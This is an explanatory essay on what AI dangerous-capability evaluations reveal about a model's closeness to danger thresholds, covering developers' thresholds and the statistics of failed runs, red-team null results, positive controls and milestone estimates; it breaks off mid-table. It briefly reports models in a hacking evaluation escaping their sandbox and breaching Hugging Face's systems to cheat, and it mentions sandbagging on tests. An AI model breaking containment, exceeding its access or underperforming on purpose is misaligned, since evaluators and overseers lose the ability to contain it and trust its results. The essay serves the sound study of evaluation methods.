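# How much AI capability evaluations reveal about closeness to dangerous thresholds

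## Capability tests, danger thresholds and what being close means

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do in use. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests on their most advanced models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests. Much of this testing focuses on abilities that could do great damage: hacking, automating AI research, and helping with biological and chemical weapons. For each of these, a developer may set a dangerous-capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards.

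Testers then have to judge from the results how close a system is to the threshold, which is hardest when the results are uniform, meaning that every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Suppose a system fails all fifty hacking tasks it attempts. It might have no hacking ability, or it might have completed nine tenths of each task and failed at the last step, so the failures alone don't show how near it is to the threshold for dangerous hacking. Fifty successes are also ambiguous, because a system that can barely manage the tasks gets the same full marks as one that could manage far harder ones.

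### From a threat to a score

Directly testing whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon would mean committing the crime, so testers work through a chain of substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In threat modelling, experts first set out who might cause the harm, by what steps, and what stops them today. If they conclude that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, the developer words a threshold around a model that makes up for that lack. Testers then need a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the dangerous one, such as finding the fault in a failed experiment on a harmless virus. The model, or a person using it, makes a number of attempts, which graders mark to produce a score, perhaps 34 out of 50. The company then has to decide whether that score on harmless viruses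 means that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

Any step in this reasoning can be wrong even if the others are right. The experts may have picked the wrong obstacle. The proxy may be easier than the real task because the testers wrote clear instructions for it, or harder because they removed internet access.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three common assessment designs, which differ mainly in how much they leave to inference. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. It takes few resources and works as long as general scores correlate with dangerous ability. A bottleneck assessment tests the skill that experts think holds attackers back; if the model cannot supply that skill, the obstacle remains. A threat simulation has novices carry out a harmless version of a core sequence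 of steps, some with the model and some without, and compares their success. It does not require guessing the right bottleneck, but it takes many people and a lot of time, and a simulation with too few participants can miss a real effect.

Even careful evaluations can test skills that are far removed from the threat they are meant to assess. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of one of Anthropic's safety judgements, covers tests for the threat of a well-resourced team using a model in place of the highly specialised experts it would need to make a novel weapon. Anthropic has used RNA sequence design as one of its automated tests for this threat. A model's skill at this task is relevant, but turning a good RNA sequence into a weapon would take a great deal more biology and logistics.

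### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's thresholds as if-then commitments, under which Anthropic applies stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. The lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is called CB-1. The system card (the safety report that goes with a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, describes a CB-1 model as one that could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". *CB Threat Models*, a set of public notes, reproduces the fuller wording, which covers creating or obtaining such weapons and also deploying them, "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A test of synthesis alone would therefore cover only part of the threshold. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic summarizes it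 as a model that functionally replaces rare expert talent.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet reported) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out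 novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when, in reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

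None of these wordings contains a score, so whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on how people judge terms like "significantly", "many" and "severe". In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Developers also change the wordings. Anthropic clarified that same threshold in April 2026 and revised the one for novel weapons in May. In August OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Such changes can bring a threshold closer to an existing model or move it farther away.

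A model's distance from a threshold matters because developers act even when the threshold has not clearly been met. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 forum post, points out that Anthropic has introduced protections while unsure whether a model had met a threshold, and also for a threshold that it judged a model had not met. The post argues for published warning levels so that outsiders could follow such decisions. That would require an agreed way to judge how far a model is from a threshold.

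### What a success establishes and a failure does not

A success on a capability test sets a lower bound on ability, because it shows that the system can do at least this much, at least some of the time. For example, if a model writes a working exploit in a test network, it can write that exploit, however often it later fails. A failure does not by itself set an upper bound, which is a level that the system's ability does not exceed. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused the request, run out of time, lacked a tool that a real attacker would have given it, or had bad luck on that attempt. The Frontier Model Forum's list of good practices includes checking for refusals and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. To get an upper bound from failures, a tester has to argue that a system with the ability would have shown it. That takes evidence about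 the test, especially about elicitation, the work of drawing out what a system can do.

A model's score sets a lower bound on its capability only if the model earned it by doing the task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts a case from OpenAI's preliminary report. In July 2026, models in an internal hacking evaluation escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Scores earned this way set no lower bound on the models' skill at the evaluation's tasks, although the break-in itself sets a rather high lower bound on their hacking skill. Even a valid lower bound applies only to the proxy task, and a tester who wants to extend it to the threat needs the whole chain of argument from the threat model down.

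How far a result should change someone's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a visitor rings a friend's doorbell and nobody answers. Silence is certain if the friend is out, and might have a one in ten chance if she is in, since she could miss the bell. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, in favour of her being out. A visitor who began with even odds should now put the odds that she is out at ten to one, a probability of about 91%. But if someone has cut the wire to the bell, silence is certain whether she is in or out. The ratio is 1, and the visitor learns nothing from the silence, however many times they ring.

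The same sum works for an evaluation, with "the system is near the threshold" and "the system is far from it" as the two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the system is near) ÷ P(result, if the system is far)

Suppose the tasks are so hard that a system near the threshold has a 90% chance of failing all of them, while a system far from it is certain to. If a system fails every task, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the system was near the threshold should lower that to 47%. The tester can't get the 90% figure from the failures themselves. It has to come from knowledge of how systems near the threshold perform on such tasks.

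### Five senses of "close"

The hypotheses in that sum rest on the words "near" and "far", and people who discuss evaluations use these for at least five quantities.

Closeness can mean distance on a scale of ability. If tasks can be ranked by difficulty and systems placed on the same scale, the distance between a system and a threshold can be measured, but only if the threshold has a place on the scale too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that scores had risen in the biological tests for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Anthropic had concluded that they were not yet high enough, but nobody outside the company could tell what score would have been. The complaint seems fair. Such scores can show that one model is better than another without showing where either stands relative to the threshold. Anthropic once tried to state a distance in advance. An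 early version of its policy mentioned a sixfold safety buffer in scaling, but in October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

Closeness can also mean the probability of success per attempt. A system that succeeds once in a hundred tries may still be dangerous if its user can easily try many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.01, that chance is 63% for a hundred attempts and 95% for three hundred. Someone probing software on their own computer may be able to make three hundred attempts, but someone growing a pathogen probably cannot, because each attempt takes weeks and risks discovery. If the system fails for the same reason every time, the attempts are not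 independent, and making more of them helps very little.

Closeness can also mean how much human help a system still needs. OpenAI includes this in its Critical threshold for hacking. The formal definition uses the phrase "without human intervention", while the plain-language version in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 announcement that a model had reached the level, is "without a person guiding each step". A system that needed help every tenth step would meet the second wording but not the first. One objection to measuring danger by independence is that AI may boost human attackers enormously before it automates anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, makes this point about the High level for hacking, which refers to automating attacks. A system that boosted attackers in this way would be close to serious harm but still some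 way off on a scale of autonomy.

Closeness can also mean how soon a later system will cross the threshold. This can differ from the other senses of closeness above because it depends on the developer's rate of progress as well as on the system under test. Two statements from Anthropic in November 2026 show the difference. One way to meet the company's threshold for automated AI research is for the pace at which AI capabilities improve to double, with AI itself causing a substantial part of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. A day later, a company filing declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. Zinner observes that the two statements are consistent,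 since Anthropic's policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. But a reader who took "met" to describe the newest model would have misread the filing.

The last sense of being close is how much the system shortens a particular actor's path to harm. The fullest recent account comes from Carter Musheno, an intern in the technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which published it. He compares the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor to a gate. The gate's height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how severe the harm would be. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder of expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and access. Every actor already has some rungs, from a novice with one or two to a state weapons programme with most of the ladder. AI can add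 some rungs, such as an explanation of uranium enrichment, but not others, such as centrifuges.

On this account, a model's distance from a dangerous threshold depends on who is using it and for what. Musheno gives the example of a project in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that were viable. The work required expert staff, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. An AI of this kind offers a novice almost nothing, but it might help a well-equipped laboratory a good deal. CSIS therefore wants testers to record the outcome and the actor they have in mind, what that actor already has, which obstacle the model weakens, and what obstacles remain. It also wants them to note any change in speed, scale, reliability,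 concealment or required expertise, and whether defenders gain from the same ability.

The ladder picture corrects the mistake of treating an impressive score as an equal danger to everyone. It is weaker as a measurement because the rungs have no common unit. Nobody can say whether two rungs of troubleshooting advice outweigh one rung of equipment, and an actor may be able to buy a missing rung. The ladders in the CSIS charts come from the author's own analysis, and they organise evidence that still has to be collected.

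### When the senses disagree

Suppose a model is tested on breaking into a practice network. Alone, it succeeds in 1 attempt out of 100, because it almost never works out which of forty machines has the flaw. When testers add one sentence naming the machine, it succeeds in 90 out of 100. Measured by its unaided success rate, the model is far from the threshold, even though one sentence of human help is all it lacks. An experienced intruder might supply that sentence in a minute, but a beginner could not supply it at all. If the next model merely learns to pick out the right machine, the unaided rate could rise from 1% to something like 90% in a single release, with no warning in the record of unaided attempts.

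Published results disagree in similar ways. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 34% of the model group did; if 50% had, about 82%. Either way, the model helped considerably with the written task. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. A trial of that size could have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't prove that the models gave no help in the laboratory. Still, judging closeness by the written protocol would put novices much nearer to recovering a virus than the laboratory result supports.

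According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the reports expert teams produced with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model was saving experts more labour on plans that graders still thought would mostly not work. A model can also fall below one of Anthropic's thresholds and still help threat actors. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but wrote in the same passage that, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

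## What follows when every attempt fails

When a system fails every attempt, there is a simple argument that the result carries no information about how close the system is to a threshold:

1. A result is evidence about closeness only if a system near the threshold and a system far from it would produce that result with different probabilities.
2. Both systems would fail every attempt.
3. So the result cannot tell a near system from a far one.

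The argument is valid, and its first premise is hard to dispute because it only restates that a likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence. The second premise is a claim about a particular test. It is true if the tasks are so hard that even a system near the threshold has no chance, or if the test is broken, like the doorbell with the cut wire. But a system near the threshold might instead succeed on a few attempts in a hundred. A long run of failures would then be surprising from that system but not from one far below the threshold, so it would be evidence that the tested system is far below.

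### How much a run of failures shows

Suppose that a near system would succeed on 5% of attempts and a far one on 0.1%, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. The near system has a 0.95²⁰ chance of failing 20 times in a row, which is 36%. For the far system the chance is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. Dividing the second by the first, 20 failures favour "far" by about 2.7 to 1. The same sum for other cases gives very different answers:

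| Success rate if near | Success rate if far | Failures in a row | Chance if near | Chance if far | Odds in favour of "far" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 20 | 36% | 98% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.6% | 90% | 153 to 1 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 100 | 82% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

Someone who started with even odds that the system is near would lower that probability to 27% after the first result, to below 1% after the second, or to about 47% after the third. In the third case, it would take about 2,300 failures to favour "far" by 10 to 1.

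So 100 failures can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on how often a near system would have succeeded. The earlier model that breaks into a practice network only once in 100 attempts, unless someone tells it which machine to attack, would fail 100 unaided attempts in a row 37% of the time. If the alternative is a far system that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, those failures favour "far" by only 2.5 to 1. If the model could never find the right machine by itself, its unaided success rate would be zero and premise 2 would be true, however near it was in other respects. Testers can recover some information in such cases by recording how a system does at each step of a long task.

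Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further than the three-line argument and hold that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on ability at all. They argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a system can do, and that more training or better tools might turn its failures into successes. For the sums above, this means the tester doesn't know how often a near system would have succeeded under the test's conditions. That is a good reason to distrust a figure like 153 to 1, but the ratio stays above 1 unless a near system would have had no chance of succeeding.

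Barnett and Thiergart claim only that a failure is not strong evidence "on its own". They accept that failures can in principle be evidence against a risk of misuse, provided the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out the system's abilities. Their objection has more force for a system acting by itself, which might use its abilities better than the testers did.

### The rule of three

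A tester with no figures for near and far systems can still work out which success rates the failures make implausible. If a system succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

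*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It closely approximates the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), even for short runs. The rule gives 15% after 20 trials and 6% after 50, while *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of work on robots and similar systems, gives exact bounds of 13.9% and 5.8%. The survey's bounds are on the failure rate when testers have seen no failures, but the calculation is the same for the success rate when they have seen no successes.

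The rule is best known from medicine, where it is usually applied to deaths or side effects that have not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explained it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects, as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters in a capability test too, because *n* counts only how many times the testers looked.

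A 95% bound of 5.8% means that if the true rate were above 5.8%, a run of 50 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 5.8%. To get a probability for the rate itself, a tester has to combine the failures with whatever else is known about the system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends doing this openly, and warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can cause errors in later calculations. For instance, someone who uses the 13.9% bound after 20 failures is treating a system that has never succeeded as one that succeeds about one time in seven.

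The rule bounds the chance of success on a single attempt, but an attacker may make many. If *n* attempts have all failed and the true rate is exactly at the bound, the chance of at least one success in another *n* attempts is 95%. Fifty failures in testing therefore give little assurance about an attacker who will try fifty times. Holding that attacker's chance of any success to 1% would require a bound of about 0.02% per attempt, which would take about 15,000 attempts in testing, all of them failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to tasks with several steps, where the answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt wipes out.

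### The rate below which a clean run shows almost nothing

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a run without a single harmful output can show. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke a model into producing something harmful, such as instructions for an attack. Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model's rate of harmful output is some elevated figure *p*, or that it is acceptable, which in most of her examples means half of *p*. If none of *n* independent prompts produces harm, the likelihood ratio of this null result is

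[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

She calculates the ratio for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, which favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. The ratio gets closer to 1 as the rates fall, because a clean run becomes almost certain at either rate.

From this Kaur derives a limit on what testing can do. For small *p* the ratio is roughly e^(−*np*/2), so a tester who wants to shift the odds by a factor of *F* needs about 2 ln(*F*)/*p* prompts. Turned round, a tester who can afford at most *N* prompts cannot get that shift from a clean run if *p* is below about 2 ln(*F*)/*N*. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that is feasible. Even a factor of two is then out of reach once the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or one harmful output in 72,000. Her figures for the number of prompts needed rise quickly as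 harm becomes rarer:

| Elevated rate | To shift the odds twofold | Tenfold | A hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How large a shift a regulator should ask for depends on how bad releasing an unsafe model would be compared with delaying a safe one. If it would be a hundred times as bad, and the regulator starts from even odds, then under Kaur's rule the regulator should ask for a hundredfold shift. At a rate of 1%, a benchmark with about a thousand prompts would be enough, but at 0.01% the test would use up nearly the whole feasible budget.

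The limit assumes a fixed scoring rule. A stricter grader who also counts borderline answers measures a more common event, which may be common enough to test for. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons, or any other category of harm, falls below the limit, and nobody has measured most of these rates well enough to say.

Evaluators may also be able to estimate the probability of a behaviour without ever observing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. They find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and use the trend to forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. This could help with short answers, but it is less clear how anyone would estimate such tiny probabilities for a hacking task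 that takes hours and hundreds of actions.

### Comparing a clean run with a single harmful output

When a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, produces no harmful outputs, Kaur puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs at 0.57%, or about one in 174. She also compares the strength of this evidence with that of a run with exactly one harmful output. The two are equally strong when the elevated rate is about 0.13%, with the clean run favouring the lower rate by 1.4 to 1 and the single harmful output favouring the higher rate by the same amount. The clean run is the stronger evidence if the elevated rate is above 0.13%, and the weaker if it is below.

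In the abstract, Kaur describes the clean run in the second case as "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which is easy to misread. A clean run of 520 favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 14 to 1. One harmful output in 520 also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. The comparison doesn't imply that a clean run could cancel out a harmful output that somebody has already found.

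### Why the choice of test matters more than its length

Kaur's formula does not require testers to use a fixed list of prompts. She writes *q*₁ for the probability that a testing procedure elicits harm from a high-risk model and *q*₀ for the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. If *n* independent runs of the procedure elicit no harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ. The strength of the evidence depends on both the number of runs and the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₀.

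Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break a high-risk model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then gives a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, which favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. The fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match that, given success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% per prompt. But if the team would break an acceptable model 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns favour "acceptable" by only 7.6 to 1. If it would break both kinds 90% of the time, its failures are no evidence either way. Kaur therefore objects to judging a red-teaming method by its attack success rate, which leaves out how the method fares against an acceptable model.

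Her paper is about how often a model produces harmful output, which depends on its willingness as well as its ability. Most of the reasoning also applies to a capability task if "success" replaces "harmful output", because the formulas require only two rates and independent attempts. But a prompt may take seconds and an attempt at a hard hacking task several hours, so 100 attempts at such a task is more realistic than 100,000. A run of 100 failures can shift the odds tenfold only if a near system would succeed on at least 2.3% of attempts, even assuming that a far system would never succeed.

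The comparison between a clean run and a single harmful output applies less well to capability testing. It works when the question is which of two rates is right, but a capability tester often wants to know whether the system can do the task at all, and one genuine success settles that. Kaur treats this as a separate question. If a test gives a false positive 1% of the time, a reproduced success favours "capable" over "incapable" by 100 to 1. When successes are rare, a null result has a ratio close to 1, so it barely favours either conclusion.

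One advantage of capability tests is that a system far from the threshold will seldom complete a hard task by luck, so *q*₀ is usually close to zero. The value of a run of failures therefore depends almost entirely on *q*₁, the chance that a system near the threshold would have succeeded. The two sides of the three-line argument disagree about *q*₁, and a tester can try to measure it.

### Positive controls

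To measure it, Kaur recommends running the same test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Medical laboratories similarly test a sample known to be infected alongside a patient's sample. If the infected sample comes back negative, the laboratory throws out the patient's negative result.

Suppose the control succeeds on 8 of 20 attempts and the system under test on none of 20. If a near system would succeed 40% of the time, the 20 failures favour "far" by more than 20,000 to 1, again assuming that a far system succeeds on 0.1% of attempts. With so few attempts, the control's true rate could plausibly be as low as 19%, which would lower the ratio to about 66 to 1, but that is still strong evidence. If the control had also failed all 20 attempts, the testers would have no grounds for thinking that a near system could have passed.

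The right control is hard to find. A model far above the threshold will show that the tasks are possible and the equipment works, but it may succeed much more often than a model that has only just reached the threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, gives a test a separate sensitivity at each level of danger, so a test that reliably detects a very dangerous system may still miss a moderately dangerous one. If the system under test recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms, the control's success rate will also overstate the chance of detecting its capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind, but almost none publish the success rates that would let outsiders weigh a null result.

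Checking that a task is solvable takes less work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns developers that when a frontier model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the usual explanation is a broken task. In one benchmark of computer tasks, for example, some instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic grader looked for the file in one particular place. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known working answer that the grader should accept. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to be hard, so 100 failures there are less suspicious than they would be in product testing. A reference solution still rules out one uninteresting reason premise 2 might be true, which is that the task can't be solved, but it doesn't show how often a near system would find the solution by itself.

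### When attempts fail together

All these calculations treat attempts as independent, but a model that misunderstands a task the first time will probably misunderstand it the tenth time too, so ten failures on that task may provide little more evidence than one.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, which runs from 0 when attempts at the same task are unrelated to 1 when they always succeed or fail together. With *m* attempts at each task, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent attempts that would give the same precision, is

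*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, shows how large the correction can be. The study used 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt, ρ, was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were only as precise as 407 independent ones. More answers to the same prompts would barely have helped. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the effective number of answers per prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ. Here the limit is 3.9 per prompt, or 465 in all. New prompts would have added far more. Neither paper is about dangerous capabilities, and the correlation on long hacking or laboratory tasks could be higher or lower.

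Correlation between attempts at the same task can greatly weaken the evidence from a run of failures. Suppose the 100 failures that favoured "far" by 153 to 1 came from ten attempts at each of ten tasks. If every attempt at the same task has the same outcome, there are only ten independent results, and the ratio falls to 1.7 to 1. With a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives an effective sample of 31, which would make the ratio a little under 5 to 1. But Kaur warns that the formula is meant to correct the variance of an estimate, and that using its result to calculate the ratio for a run with no successes gives only a rough guide. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary from task to task and gives about 11 to 1 for this example. By either method, ten failures on each of ten tasks are much weaker evidence than one failure on each of a hundred different tasks.

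The mistake is easier to make in adaptive testing. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's sense, and counting the prompts as separate trials greatly overstates the evidence. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

It can be hard to tell from a published report what the unit is. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur treats each prompt as one trial and gets a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to every prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and the share of those that are harmful can't be calculated from the published figures.

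### Kaur's reply to the critics

Kaur argues that a safety benchmark can be useless for one claim and adequate for another, and that a laboratory can work out which before running it. Her paper is partly a reply to people who conclude that these benchmarks are close to worthless. She agrees with them that samples are often too small, that attack success rates seldom allow fair comparisons between systems, and that a model that refuses one wording of a request may comply with another. But at a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model below 5%, and seven of the eight test suites she examined are at least that large. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. She compares this with medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to demand larger and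 better-planned trials, and nobody concluded that trials were uninformative.

This seems right as an answer to the blanket claim, and it also answers the argument at the start of this section, since both depend on how a risky system would have behaved on the test. It is a weaker answer to critics who worry about what happens after the test. CSET's *How to improve AI red teaming* argues that current red-teaming can reveal a weakness but can't provide concrete assurances of safety or quantify a model's risks. Kaur does give a number, 0.57%, but it bounds the rate only for prompts like those in the test. She acknowledges that a clean run places no upper bound on harm in deployment without some further assumption linking the test to real use. For a capability test, the tester would similarly have to show that the tasks resemble what an attacker would want done.

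Kaur is open about the limits of her evidence. The mathematics is elementary, and she traces the central bound to a 1983 medical paper. For her audit of the eight suites, she assumed harm rates based on sparse published estimates and applied the same rates to every suite, including one that measures whether models wrongly refuse safe requests. The paper is also a preprint from a company research group, APIsec Research Labs. Readers can check the formulas by hand, so these limits mainly affect her conclusion that present benchmarks are adequate for common harms, which depends on the true rates being near the ones she assumed.

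## Measuring partial progress on tasks of many steps

When every attempt at a long task fails, scoring only completion gives zero each time. Recording how far each attempt got may still show differences between attempts and between models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed ways to use such records to estimate the chance of finishing the whole task. They tested agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and act over many steps. Under their procedure, testers first run the whole task several times and count successes. If there are none, they fall back on milestones, then on expert help, and finally on a solution written by a human.

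### Milestones, expert help and the golden solution

Milestones are the ordered steps into which testers divide a task. If an agent can finish only by passing all of them in order, its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each one:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

Testers estimate the success rate at each milestone separately by starting the agent from a prepared state in which the earlier steps are already complete. Suppose a task has two milestones and an agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes one full run in 400. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the tester has a 99% chance of seeing at least one success at both, and can multiply the two observed rates to estimate the rate for the full task. With the same effort, the tester could make about 190 full runs, because most would end at the first milestone, but there is a 62% chance that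 all of them would fail.

If the agent never passes some milestone, the testers turn to a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, they sample *N* possible actions from the model and rank them by the probability that the model assigns to each. An expert reads down the list and takes the first action that seems to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received, and Phuong and colleagues measure this help in bits. Choosing the action in position *i* costs

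log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits

Choosing the top action counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.6 bits and the third as 3.6. Each bit halves the estimated probability that the agent would have succeeded alone, so a choice in position *i* multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). If the expert chooses the first action, then the third, then the first again, the agent has received 5.6 bits of help and the estimate is ½ × 1/12 × ½, or about 2%.

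The last resort is the golden solution, a complete solution that a human has written. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers can therefore calculate the probability that the model would have produced exactly the human's solution, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(solution) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ given *x*₁) × …

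If the solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the probability of that exact solution is about 7 in 10 billion. The model's real chance of success can't be lower than that, but it could be millions of times higher, because other solutions would also work, including the same code with a variable renamed. A tiny figure from this method therefore doesn't show that the model is unlikely to succeed.

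### Testing the estimates against measured success rates

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone and expert methods on tasks that models could sometimes complete, so that the estimates could be compared with real success rates. It used ten tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. GPT-4o attempted most of them and GPT-3.5 the easier ones. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times.

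They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right value at every milestone, in order, while outcome grading counted only the final answer. The table gives both pass rates and the two estimates, with the upper end of the milestone method's 97.5% interval in brackets.

| Task | Final answer right | Every milestone right, in order | Milestone estimate (upper end) | Expert estimate |
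|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 30% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 20% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 38% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 46% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 73% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 5.5% |
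| Fibonacci number | 29% | 27% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 1.7% |
| Quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |

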